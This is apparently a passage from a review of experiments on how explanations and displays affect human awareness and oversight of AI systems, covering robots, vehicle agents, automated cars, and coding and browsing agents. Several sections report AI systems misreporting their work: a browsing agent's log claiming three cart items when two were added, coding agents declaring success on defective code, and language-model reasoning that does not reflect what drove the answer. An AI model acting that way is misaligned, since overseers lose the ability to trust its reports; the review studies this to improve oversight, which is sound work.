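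In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with a very different agent. A person and an AI-controlled partner had to build a house together in Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and build things. The partner chose its actions with a small decision tree, a diagram in which two yes-or-no questions in a row lead to one of four actions. It used another tree of the same size to infer what the person was doing.

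In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: a display with no explanation, one with a short phrase stating what the partner had decided, and one showing the decision trees with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game and asked three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness.

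Perception was equally good under all three conditions, probably because everyone could already see the partner's own view of the game. Both the phrase and the trees improved comprehension. Only the trees improved projection compared with no explanation, and the effect was again modest. (It comes to roughly 8% of the variation, calculated from the published test statistic.)

That makes sense, because the phrase described one decision and the trees contained the rule for all of them. Someone who reads "collecting wood" knows what the partner is doing now, but may not know that the partner will switch to stone once the chest has enough wood (a made-up rule, for illustration), which the tree would show.

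The test favoured the trees to some extent. Some comprehension questions were about which features of the game the partner took into account, and some projection questions were about what it would do if those features changed. The trees displayed this information, so people could answer by remembering the diagram. This knowledge is still useful, and the insulin delivery experiment shows that a display can contain relevant facts without improving predictions. But the result would be more convincing if people had also noticed something the questions didn't cover, such as a partner that had stopped following its tree.

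### Choosing between an agent's plans

Better test scores matter little if an overseer still makes the same decisions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) studied decisions directly. College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for every mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. The students did eight missions with each of three displays. One showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third added both the reasoning and the predicted outcomes and uncertainty.

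In three of the eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it left out outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been right in the other five. To do better, participants had to notice when the agent had left something out.

Performance, trust and perceived usability all increased as the display became more detailed. With the most detailed display, participants were best at accepting the agent's good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones. They took no longer to decide and didn't report a heavier workload.

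This strongly supports showing an agent's reasoning, at least for errors in which the agent has missed a relevant factor. If an agent lists fuel, distance and weather as the factors behind its route, an operator who has just read about an ambush on that road can see that the agent hasn't allowed for it. Similarly, if the insulin system lists the factors it considered, a user about to go for a run can see that exercise isn't among them.

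The display would help less if the agent had the right information but handled it badly. If an image classifier mistakes a shadow for a vehicle, the display may give "vehicle on the road" as the reason for a detour, and the operator has no outside information to check it against. Mercado and colleagues tested only errors that arose because the agent lacked the right information. They measured performance, trust, workload and usability, but not awareness, so one can only infer that better awareness led to the better decisions.

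Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). Every display now showed the agent's reasoning, some also showed predictions, and the most detailed one added uncertainty. Performance was again best with the most detailed display, and workload did not rise, but this time people took longer to respond as the information increased.

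Whether extra information slows people down seems to depend heavily on the layout, which may explain why the two experiments had different results on response time. The first put much of the added information in the map, through the appearance of the vehicles and a pie chart, along with some text. The second moved most of it to a separate area below the map, as text and sliding scales, so people may have needed longer to look back and forth. In an older experiment by Helldin and colleagues, also on military decisions, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed them down and increased their workload.

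Showing uncertainty improved people's decisions about plans but not their awareness of the supply robot. This is plausible, because knowing that a plan is risky can help someone choose between two plans, but someone watching a robot walk to a meeting point has no choice to make.

### When explanations slow people down

In Paleja and colleagues' second experiment, 30 new participants built the house themselves alongside the AI partner. All of them had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They first built the house alone, which gave the researchers a measure of skill, and then built it three more times with a partner. The researchers told them they would meet three different partners, but all three ran the same program and differed only in their explanations. The score was the time the pair took to finish.

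The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided participants into 13 novices and 17 experts. The novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation. The decision trees did not help them, and they were significantly slower with the trees than with the phrase. The experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower with both trees than with only the one that controlled the partner's actions.

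Of the three displays, the trees gave people the best awareness in the first experiment, but in the second they didn't help novices and made experts perform worse. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a fair idea of what a sensible partner would do, so reading the explanation took their attention away from the game and told them little they needed to know. This is a good explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers also divided people into novices and experts after seeing how the building times were distributed, and the groups are small, so the difference needs to be replicated.

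The result also does not show that experts should oversee AI systems without explanations. The researchers had fine-tuned the partner in a pilot study with 30 people to make it as cooperative as possible, so the experts had no faults to discover. When a system works, reading its explanations takes time and does not make the task faster. The benefit would come when the system fails. A patient who spends ten seconds a day reading why the pump has chosen a dose spends about an hour a year on it. That hour is wasted if the pump never makes a mistake, but worthwhile if the reading prevents one overdose.

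Participants' ratings of their partners didn't match their performance. On average, they rated the partner with the decision trees as more intelligent than the one with no explanation, and reported a better working relationship with it. Paleja and colleagues report that novices and experts gave similar ratings. A company that chose its display based on users' preferences would have chosen the trees and slowed down its most skilled users.

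### A robot that shows what it is looking at

The robot in *Mirror Eyes* runs on a large language model, whereas much of the earlier work used agents with fixed rules. The model interprets spoken requests, collects information about the scene and picks actions from a set of tools, as software agents built on such models do. The robot has two arms and a head with a screen that displays a pair of eyes.

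In one condition, the eyes and head turned towards whatever the robot was attending to. In the other, each pupil also contained a small camera image of that object or place, like a reflection. The researchers did not explain the eyes to the participants. Each of the 33 participants made three requests under each condition, such as "put the red bottle onto the red plate", and had to say "stop" if the robot made a mistake. In two of every three trials, the robot either picked up the wrong object or took the right object to the wrong plate.

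The reflections had a large effect on how aware participants felt. Their average SIPA score was 4.9 out of 6 with the reflections and 3.42 without. Participants also stopped the robot sooner with the reflections, catching a wrong object after an average of 4.66 seconds instead of 5.52, and a wrong plate after 14.58 seconds instead of 15.76.

With the reflections, people felt far better informed and reacted about a second earlier. They could have reacted much sooner, because the robot looked at its target plate well before it moved towards it. A few participants did stop it around ten seconds earlier than was usual without the reflections, but most seem to have noticed the glance at the wrong plate and waited until the arm moved. The researchers suggest that participants had good reason to hesitate, because the reflection shows what the robot is looking at but not why. A glance at the white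 plate might mean that the robot is about to put the bottle there, or only that it is checking where things are.

A line of text such as "next: white plate" would remove the ambiguity, but it would make people read instead of watching the arm. More practice might also help, since everyone in the experiment had only three trials with each version. With more experience, people might learn to trust the glance and benefit more from it. The benefit might also shrink if people stopped looking at the robot's eyes after working with it for a month.

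The paper's statistics imply about 128 recorded stops out of a possible 132, so participants seem to have caught almost every mistake under both conditions. The experiment could therefore show that people react faster, but it had little room to show that they miss fewer mistakes. Participants also knew they were there to catch mistakes and met one in most trials, unlike a warehouse worker whose robot makes one mistake a week.

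The difference between showing the present state and showing the next step matters even more for agents that work on a computer. If an agent displays "deleting the old customer records", the user learns about the deletion while it is happening. If it displays "next: delete the old customer records" and waits, the user can still object. With a fast agent, the user has time to object after seeing the preview only if the designers build in a pause.

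### Why more information can make things worse

Another of the military projects gives the clearest demonstration that an explanation can be too detailed. Wright and colleagues asked people to guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route. Some participants got no reason for the recommendation, while others read a short one, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third version added the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

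In the first experiment, participants knew about the original route but not about the alternative. The short reason made them less inclined to accept the agent's recommendations uncritically, and they chose better routes without a heavier workload. Participants who were also given the time did about as badly as those given no reason, and both of these groups said they trusted the agent more than the group given only the short reason did.

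The problem was probably that participants didn't know what to do with the two extra words, which were too few to overload anyone's capacity to read. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or spread. To use the number, participants needed to know how quickly fog changes, and they had other tasks waiting. Accepting the recommendation would have been easier than working this out.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer helped. The reasons seem to have done more harm than good for people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency. People with low scores coped better. An explanation is most valuable when it fills a gap in what the user knows. When the user already has the information, it adds reading and may make some people more likely to agree with the agent.

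Workload questionnaires may not detect this kind of drawback. The experiments with the supply robot and the vehicle plans, and the first RoboLeader experiment, all produced reassuring workload results. But people can keep their workload steady by skipping the explanation or by giving less attention to something else. A radiologist who reads a paragraph about each highlighted region might report a normal workload but spend less time looking at the scan itself. Researchers would notice this only if they measured performance on the neglected task. Sanneman and Shah advise designers to consider workload when deciding both how often to give explanations and what to put in them.

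When an agent works through many steps, how often it explains itself may matter more than the content of its explanations. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to reorganize a company's files and writes a reason for each that takes ten seconds to read. A supervisor would need about 33 minutes to read them all, perhaps much longer than the agent needed to do the work. Someone who faced this every day would read the first few, see that they were sensible, and skip to the end. A more useful display would show the plan at the start, highlight the steps that can't be undone, and keep the other reasons available for when something goes wrong.

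Designers have tried layered explanations of this kind in air traffic control. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* describes an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off at a single-runway airport. The assistant explains each change in text, and controllers can click on the explanation to open more detailed versions. This saves reading, but it relies on controllers to know when they need the detail, and a controller who is wrongly sure that a change makes sense has no reason to click.

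Graphics can also reduce how much an operator has to read. Chen and colleagues describe a map of uncrewed vehicles in which larger icons mark the vehicles that can reach the target soonest, and faint icons mark those without the right equipment. An operator can quickly see why the agent passed over the closest vehicle. However, a graphic that contains too much information is also hard to read. Chen and colleagues describe another icon that combines five kinds of evidence about trust and risk, but they warn that it takes a long time to learn and that two versions with different meanings may look nearly the same.

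Numbers that express uncertainty are particularly easy to misread. An increase in reliability from 95% to 99% reduces errors from one in 20 cases to one in 100, but it looks small. In an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues, a graphical display of the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability, even when the probability came with an explanation of the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path to the graphical display didn't significantly improve accuracy.

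Chen and colleagues also recommend that military displays express outcomes as chances of success rather than failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when they think about losses. This may help a commander who has to choose a plan, but it seems a mistake when the user's job is to catch errors. Telling overseers that "1 in 20 of these is wrong" encourages them to check, whereas the equivalent "95% likely to be correct" encourages them to move on.

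### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations will also raise trust in incorrect results, as well as correct ones, if people accept a result merely because it comes with reasons. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from language models had this effect.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) looked at several kinds of explanation for AI advice on meals for people with diabetes. Each of their 108 participants answered 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's answer, and with the AI's answer plus one of six kinds of support. For 18 participants, the support was pictures showing what the AI had paid attention to. These participants rated the system's reliability higher at the end than at the start (6.0 compared with 5.28), but the pictures didn't significantly increase their engagement with its advice. Chen, Luo and Sra think these participants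 probably accepted the output without reflecting on the reasoning.

This fits the idea of persuasion without content, but doesn't prove it. The participants' opinion of the system may have improved because they had spent longer with it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether text or pictures made people's answers more accurate, so it is hard to say whether the higher ratings were deserved.

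A different group of 18 gave significantly more accurate answers when they could see how confident the AI was, which took very little effort to process. Questions that the AI asked to make people think about its advice took the most effort and brought no significant improvement. A chart of the AI's past performance took as little effort as the confidence figures by the researchers' measure, but its effect on accuracy was not significant, so the results don't show that explanations are better when they take less effort to process. With 18 people in each group, such differences could easily be due to chance.

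A better test would show one group the actual reasons for a result, another group nothing, and a third group an empty explanation, which is text of the same length and tone that gives no information about how the system reached the result. The insulin system, for example, might show the third group a message that it had "carefully analysed all your data to find the best dose for you". Many patients would find that reassuring, and equally so on the night when the system lost an injection from its records. If the empty text raised trust as much as the real one, the reasons themselves would have contributed nothing to the increase.

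### When the explanation doesn't match the processing

In the experiments above, participants could usually trust explanations to reflect how the system worked. The decision trees in Minecraft were the program that controlled the partner. The robot's eyes turned towards objects because its plan involved them, even when the plan was wrong. For the vehicle missions, the researchers used a simulated agent that they could set to show more or less information.

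Many explanations of current AI systems don't have this guarantee. One common method, LIME, explains a complicated classifier's decision by fitting a much simpler model that imitates the classifier on similar inputs. Users then read a description of the simpler model, which may be accurate enough for most cases but wrong for the unusual ones that an overseer most needs to catch. A language model's written reasoning raises a related problem. The model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the answer. It may give a plausible argument for a conclusion that depended on something else, such as a hint in the user's question.

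Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the processing that produced the result, even if that processing was wrong. Suppose the insulin calculator counts an injection twice and subtracts 4 units instead of 2. If it displays "active insulin: −4 units", the explanation is faithful and the user could spot the mistake. If it displays "−2 units", the explanation is unfaithful and hides the fault, though the user could still notice that the numbers on the screen don't add up to the dose. With a neural network or a page of fluent reasoning, the user usually has no sum to check.

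For awareness, an unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. It can leave users with a clear, confident and false account of what the system is doing, and they would give that system high ratings on the SIPA scale. A knowledge test would miss the problem too if researchers took its correct answers from the explanation. They have to take them from the system's behaviour. If an agent claims that it rejected a supplier because of late deliveries, they can change the delivery record, keep everything else the same, and see whether it still rejects the supplier. If it does, late deliveries were not decisive, whatever the agent wrote. (They might still have been one of several sufficient reasons, so one such check doesn't settle the matter.)

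Ordinary users could do this occasionally for decisions that they can repeat safely, but not with a live insulin pump or an agent that has already sent an email. So someone else has to test whether explanations are faithful before users rely on them, and a display should show which lines are direct records of what the system did. For example, "Opened contract A, did not open contract B" can come from a log, while "Contract B was irrelevant" is the agent's own account.

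### How far displays change each level of awareness

The experiments that measured awareness level by level give a fairly consistent picture:

| What the display added | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot: forecasts | No difference | Better | Better |
| Supply robot: uncertainty as well | No difference | No further gain | No further gain |
| Minecraft partner: a phrase about its decision | No difference | Better | No significant gain reported |
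| Minecraft partner: its decision trees | No difference | Better | Better |
| Insulin delivery system: more inputs (ratings) | Higher in later rounds | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Perception stayed the same in the first four rows because participants could already see the basic facts. Felt perception did change in the insulin experiment, which withheld some of those facts. Designers who want users to predict a system have had more success with forecasts and rules than with additional data. But the Minecraft partner's rules fit into a small diagram, which helped. No such diagram exists for the random forest in the insulin experiment, which had twelve inputs.

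It is much harder to say whether better awareness caused better oversight. Paleja and colleagues measured awareness in one group and building speed in another, because interruptions for the test might have disturbed the builders. This means nobody can check whether the people who understood the partner best also worked best with it. The *Mirror Eyes* experiment collected SIPA ratings and stopping times from the same people, but it didn't test what they knew. To connect awareness to oversight, researchers would have to measure actual awareness and error detection in the same participants, in separate runs, and check whether the display still improved error detection among people with equal awareness. If it did, the display would be helping in some way other than by raising awareness.

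That other way may be by giving advice. A display that predicts the outcomes of two plans shows something of how the agent reasons, but it also tells the user which plan will probably work better, and the user can pick that plan without understanding the agent. Similarly, a patient who reads that glucose will settle at 80 can eat a biscuit without knowing that the system counts active insulin. This advice is good as long as the forecast is right. If the system has counted an injection that never happened, the patient will still eat the biscuit and end up with high blood sugar. Only a patient who checks the active insulin as well as the forecast has a chance of noticing the cause.

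## Experiments on catching errors and intervening

A display can raise a user's score on a knowledge test without helping them stop any wrong results. To study oversight, researchers have people work with a system that sometimes fails, and record which failures they catch and how they respond. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways an overseer can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds faulty results and decides whether to override them. Synergy also requires the person to leave correct results alone, so that the person and system together may do better than either would alone.

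Synergy is hard to achieve because overseers also make mistakes. The diabetes patient who overrides a correct dose of 5.5 units would have been safer without the power to intervene. A fair test of oversight has to count the good results people reject as well as the bad ones they let through.

### Oversight as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, treating an error in a system's output as the signal. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, letting it pass is a miss, and objecting to a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the overseer objects to.

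Both rates depend on the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and on their threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault they need before they object. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer objects to correct and wrong outputs equally often, and so can't tell them apart.

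Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. An overseer objects to 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, so d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. The table compares this overseer with one who is better at recognizing errors and one who is only more suspicious:

| Overseer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
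| Original | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 20 | 95 |
| Better informed | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 35 | 95 |
| Merely warier | 70% | about 31% | 1.03 | 35 | about 290 |

A study that reported only hits would find the same improvement in the last two rows. It could credit a new display with raising awareness when the display had only made people nervous, since someone who objected to every output would catch all 50 errors. The false alarm rate is also needed to show whether people have become better at telling good outputs from bad.

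Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates. The original overseer judges 875 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while someone who approves everything without looking gets 950 right but catches no errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies signal detection to language models that review recommendations, points out that accuracy can change because the reviewer has become better at detecting errors or because it has become more inclined to flag them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that when people receive AI advice, two designs can lead to the same accuracy even though one has shifted people's thresholds.

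A lower threshold may still be worthwhile. The warier overseer catches 15 more errors than the original one but raises about 195 more false alarms, or 13 for each extra error caught. If a radiologist spends two minutes rereading a scan after each false alarm, detecting one more bleed takes 26 minutes of rereading, which is well worth the time. The same shift would be disastrous for a patient who injects the wrong dose at every false alarm. The best threshold also depends on whether the person or the AI is more often right. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral threshold works best when the two are about equally accurate. Accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate, but can hurt when the person is.

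To score how well people catch errors, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, which is easy enough when the output is a dose or a sum. Langer and colleagues note that when overseers are supposed to catch unfair decisions, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, because an objection that counts as a hit under one standard may be a false alarm under another.

### A landing on Mars

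Two experiments varied what people knew about a situation and recorded whether they still followed wrong advice. Participants recruited online played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, who had to execute or abort the landing of a probe. They made an initial decision, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer" (actually a fixed script), and then made a final decision.

The researchers varied how much participants knew about the landing conditions. One group saw no information about them. A second group viewed three screens that showed the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third group viewed the same screens and had to answer a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. All participants then saw six charts of the planned trajectory with the dangerous zones shaded, and half had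 to mark each chart as good, bad or maybe.

*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) reports on 90 people who worked with a computer that was always right. Before they saw its recommendation, the answers of people who knew the conditions mostly matched the computer's 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people who didn't know them. Afterwards, agreement was about 90% in every group, because the people without the information had switched to the computer's answer. Since the computer never erred, switching to its answer was the right choice. The result shows that the information helped people judge the landing for themselves, but not that it helped them catch errors.

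*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports that experiment again, with identical statistics, and adds a second. In the second, another 90 people worked with a computer that was right in 60% of the scenarios and failed under a particular weather condition, which the researchers didn't reveal. When the computer was wrong, participants who knew the landing conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it. Their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%, while agreement with correct advice tended to rise towards 100%.

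If both trends are real, the hit rate rose to about 60% without an increase in false alarms, which would suggest better sensitivity, meaning that participants were better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. General suspicion would have reduced agreement with correct advice too. However, Srivastava and colleagues report a significance test only for the scenarios with wrong advice, so the evidence about false alarms is weaker. Participants' trust in the computer's capabilities did not differ significantly with what they knew about the conditions, but they reported more effort and mental demand when they had the extra information.

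The researchers meant to change awareness, but they had no test of it that all groups could take. They used agreement with the computer, before its recommendation appeared, as a crude measure of shared awareness. This comes very close to measuring performance twice, and agreeing with the computer when it is wrong is hardly a sign of awareness. The researchers acknowledge that they can't verify that the information raised awareness.

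Another explanation is possible. Participants who saw the conditions were also told the computer's assessment of whether those conditions were safe, which was correct even in the experiment with the unreliable computer. Someone who had just been told that the conditions were risky would have reason to doubt a bad recommendation to land, even without understanding the weather screen.

People had to mark the trajectory charts, which required them to attend to every chart, but this did not significantly change their agreement with wrong advice. Attending to the proposed plan seems to have been less useful than having separate information about where the probe would land.

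### How often people follow wrong advice

Even the best-informed participants in the Mars experiment made their own decision first, then went along with about 40% of the computer's wrong recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

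Some recent experiments found little automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something, received advice that might contradict their answer, and could then change it. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of 1,592 trials, and cadets at West Point, the U.S. military academy, did so in 3.9% of theirs. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias among pathologists in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment.

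These percentages can understate how often people fail to catch wrong advice. The 9.0% is 143 of all 1,592 trials, which apparently included trials with correct advice. If so, the share of wrong recommendations that people followed must be higher. In the example of the 1,000 outputs, the original overseer misses 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%, but those 30 are only 3% of all outputs.

In both experiments, participants also formed an opinion before they saw the system's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this order among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Many overseers instead see the system's result first. For example, the patient with the insulin calculator sees 5.5 on the screen before doing any calculation, if they do one at all.

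Professional training does not remove the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Systematically biased AI recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations, which should have made the system's processing easier to follow, didn't eliminate the effect.

Motivation may partly explain why studies disagree about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had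 no reason to review the recommendations properly. That is a separate issue from whether they lacked awareness, which studies of automation bias usually infer from people's mistakes.

That inference is risky, because automation bias can have different causes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 argument that it comes from how people divide their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions both overlooked cues and people who regard the system as superior to their own judgment. For example, one doctor might not notice a shadow on a scan, while another sees it and thinks it looks like a fracture, but defers to a program that detects none.

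In signal detection terms, overlooking cues lowers sensitivity, while deference raises the threshold for objecting. Better awareness of the scan would help the doctor who overlooked the shadow. The doctor who deferred already saw the shadow, and may need to know how often the program misses fractures, or to have a boss who doesn't treat every override as a mistake. Researchers could distinguish overlooking from deference by asking participants what they noticed before asking what they decided.

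Remedies can also reduce one kind of error but increase another. With selective prediction, a system withholds its output when its confidence is too low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this limited the overall harm from automation bias among clinicians but increased false negatives, in which they missed a condition that was present.

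### Taking control of an automated car

Research on automated driving measures awareness more often. Much of it concerns Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and prompts the driver to take over when it can't continue. In a typical simulator experiment, the driver does something else until a takeover request appears, and then has a few seconds to deal with a hazard such as a stationary car. Researchers record how quickly and well the driver responds.

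Reaction time doesn't show whether a driver responded correctly. A driver can grab the wheel after one second and swerve into an overtaking car. *PADA-AD Test*, a standardized method for takeover experiments, sorts measures by whether they mainly reflect perception, awareness and decision, or action. It classes the time until the driver switches off the automation as a measure of perception. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* relates drivers' eye movements to how fast they react, so it leaves open whether the faster drivers also did the right thing.

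*Highly automated driving* uses a stricter outcome, counting a takeover as successful only if the driver hits neither the obstacle nor any of the approaching cars. To measure awareness, the researchers showed drivers a drawing of the road at the moment of the takeover request, with only their own car and the obstacle, and asked them to add the other vehicles they had seen. Unlike most oversight experiments, this one both tests actual awareness and records success for the same person in the same event.

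The experiment's weakness is that the drivers took the test after the takeover. Someone who has just collided with a car from the left will remember that car. Some of the least aware drivers would therefore look well informed, which would hide part of any real link between awareness and success. Freezing the simulator at the takeover request would avoid this but would interrupt the takeover that the researchers want to observe.

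Other experiments make different compromises in measuring awareness. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* uses SAGAT, a test that pauses a task for factual questions, with only two questions for each level of awareness, so a driver can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on a level. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* has drivers rate their own awareness with SART after each trial. Because workload affects SART scores, a warning that leaves more time could raise the score just by making the takeover less hectic.

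*Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* (Ding, Murzello and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator experiment at the University of Waterloo in which drivers with higher SAGAT scores spread their attention over more parts of the scene. Gaze spread was linearly related to awareness only after drivers had perceived the hazard. This links awareness to where people look, which comes before avoiding a crash.

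Takeover experiments mostly test drivers' awareness of the road. This is reasonable when the car requests the handover, because the automation is about to stop driving and its reasoning no longer matters much. The request also alerts the driver to the problem, and detecting a problem is otherwise the hardest part of the overseer's job. If the car fails to detect that it has reached its limits, for example because it mistakes a white lorry for the sky, it doesn't request a handover. The driver then has to notice the failure before taking over, and it helps to know what the car can't detect.

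### Supervising agents that write code

Software agents often fail without warning. An AI coding agent receives a goal in plain language, edits the files itself and reports that it has finished, whether or not the code does what the user wanted. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around the difference between failures that come with a warning and silent ones.

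Thirty-six participants with at least basic knowledge of Python each used an agent to write six short functions. The agent wrote correct code for two of the functions. For two others, its code contained an error and failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. The code for the remaining two had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions for all participants included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and change the code, test it with their own data or question the agent.

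In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but a participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would see a balance of $50 instead of zero.

Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the defect.

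In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, so missed defects were rarely due to a complete lack of checking. But in only 40 cases did they examine something the task made risky, such as how the code handled refunds. In 35 of those cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, in 30 they recognized it, and in 26 they repaired it. They repaired two other defects by different routes. Participants who tested something risky usually went on to repair the defect. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, came among those who reran the example or asked the agent to "check" its own work.

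After seeing how their first three solutions had fared, participants repaired 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, which suggests a lower threshold for judging code defective. But participants made additional checks about as often as before, and more of those checks were relevant, which suggests better sensitivity. The reported results don't include a false alarm rate, such as how often people "repaired" correct code, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from wariness alone.

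Dissanayake and colleagues measured how aware people felt and what they did, but not what they knew about the agent or its code. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking almost one point more thorough for the defect they caught. A rating may therefore be informative when researchers compare it with the same person's other ratings. But participants gave their ratings after the task, and finding a bug is likely to make people feel thorough.

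Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish participants who resolved a defect from those who missed it. Typing was more informative, as those who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, so a company that measured its overseers by their activity could reward the ones who miss defects.

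Developers who use agents at work seem to rely on similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers treat test results as guarantees that code is correct. This habit can let silent defects through. Reading the code can also miss problems, because an agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a password file, may never appear in the code it delivers (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Overseers can stop these actions only when the agent asks for permission, and people often pay little attention to such requests.

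### Reviewing what a browsing agent did

Agents that operate a web browser leave a long record of their steps, with screenshots and comments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such records help people find errors. Its three studies of an agent called Magentic-UI had 12 participants each.

In the first, people used the agent for everyday tasks while it displayed its steps. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it without seeing the cart.

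The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished task. Participants detected the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who approved a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable, but a plan can look reasonable even when one of its steps is careless.

For the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a new display. It showed whether the agent had met each requirement, which assumptions it had made, and where in the record to find the evidence. Participants used the old display or the new one to review answers from real runs of the agent. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement.

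The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old display and just as many with the new one. Accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

The new display also made people more confident when they approved a wrong answer. Their average confidence in these cases was 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old display. The green ticks may partly explain this, because they reflected the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real benefit, and the study didn't test what participants understood. But the design is a plausible example of a display that makes people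 feel better informed without helping them catch more errors.

### Awareness of the system and awareness of the world

In these experiments, people did better when they knew more about the task or the world the system acted on. Information about conditions on Mars reduced agreement with wrong advice. People caught more errors with a list of what the user had asked for than with a flowchart of what the agent had done. In the coding experiment, advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

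This makes sense for errors that people can catch by checking the output alone. Someone who knows that refunds matter can find the missing refunds without understanding how a language model writes code. The agent's account of its work, however, contains the same mistake as the work.

These experiments hardly tested awareness of a system's processing, so they do not show that such awareness is useless. People can be familiar with agents without knowing what a particular agent has just done and why. It is also not always clear what counts as awareness of processing. People who saw the conditions on Mars had some information processing awareness, because those conditions were also the computer's inputs, but they had no account of how the computer turned the inputs into a recommendation.

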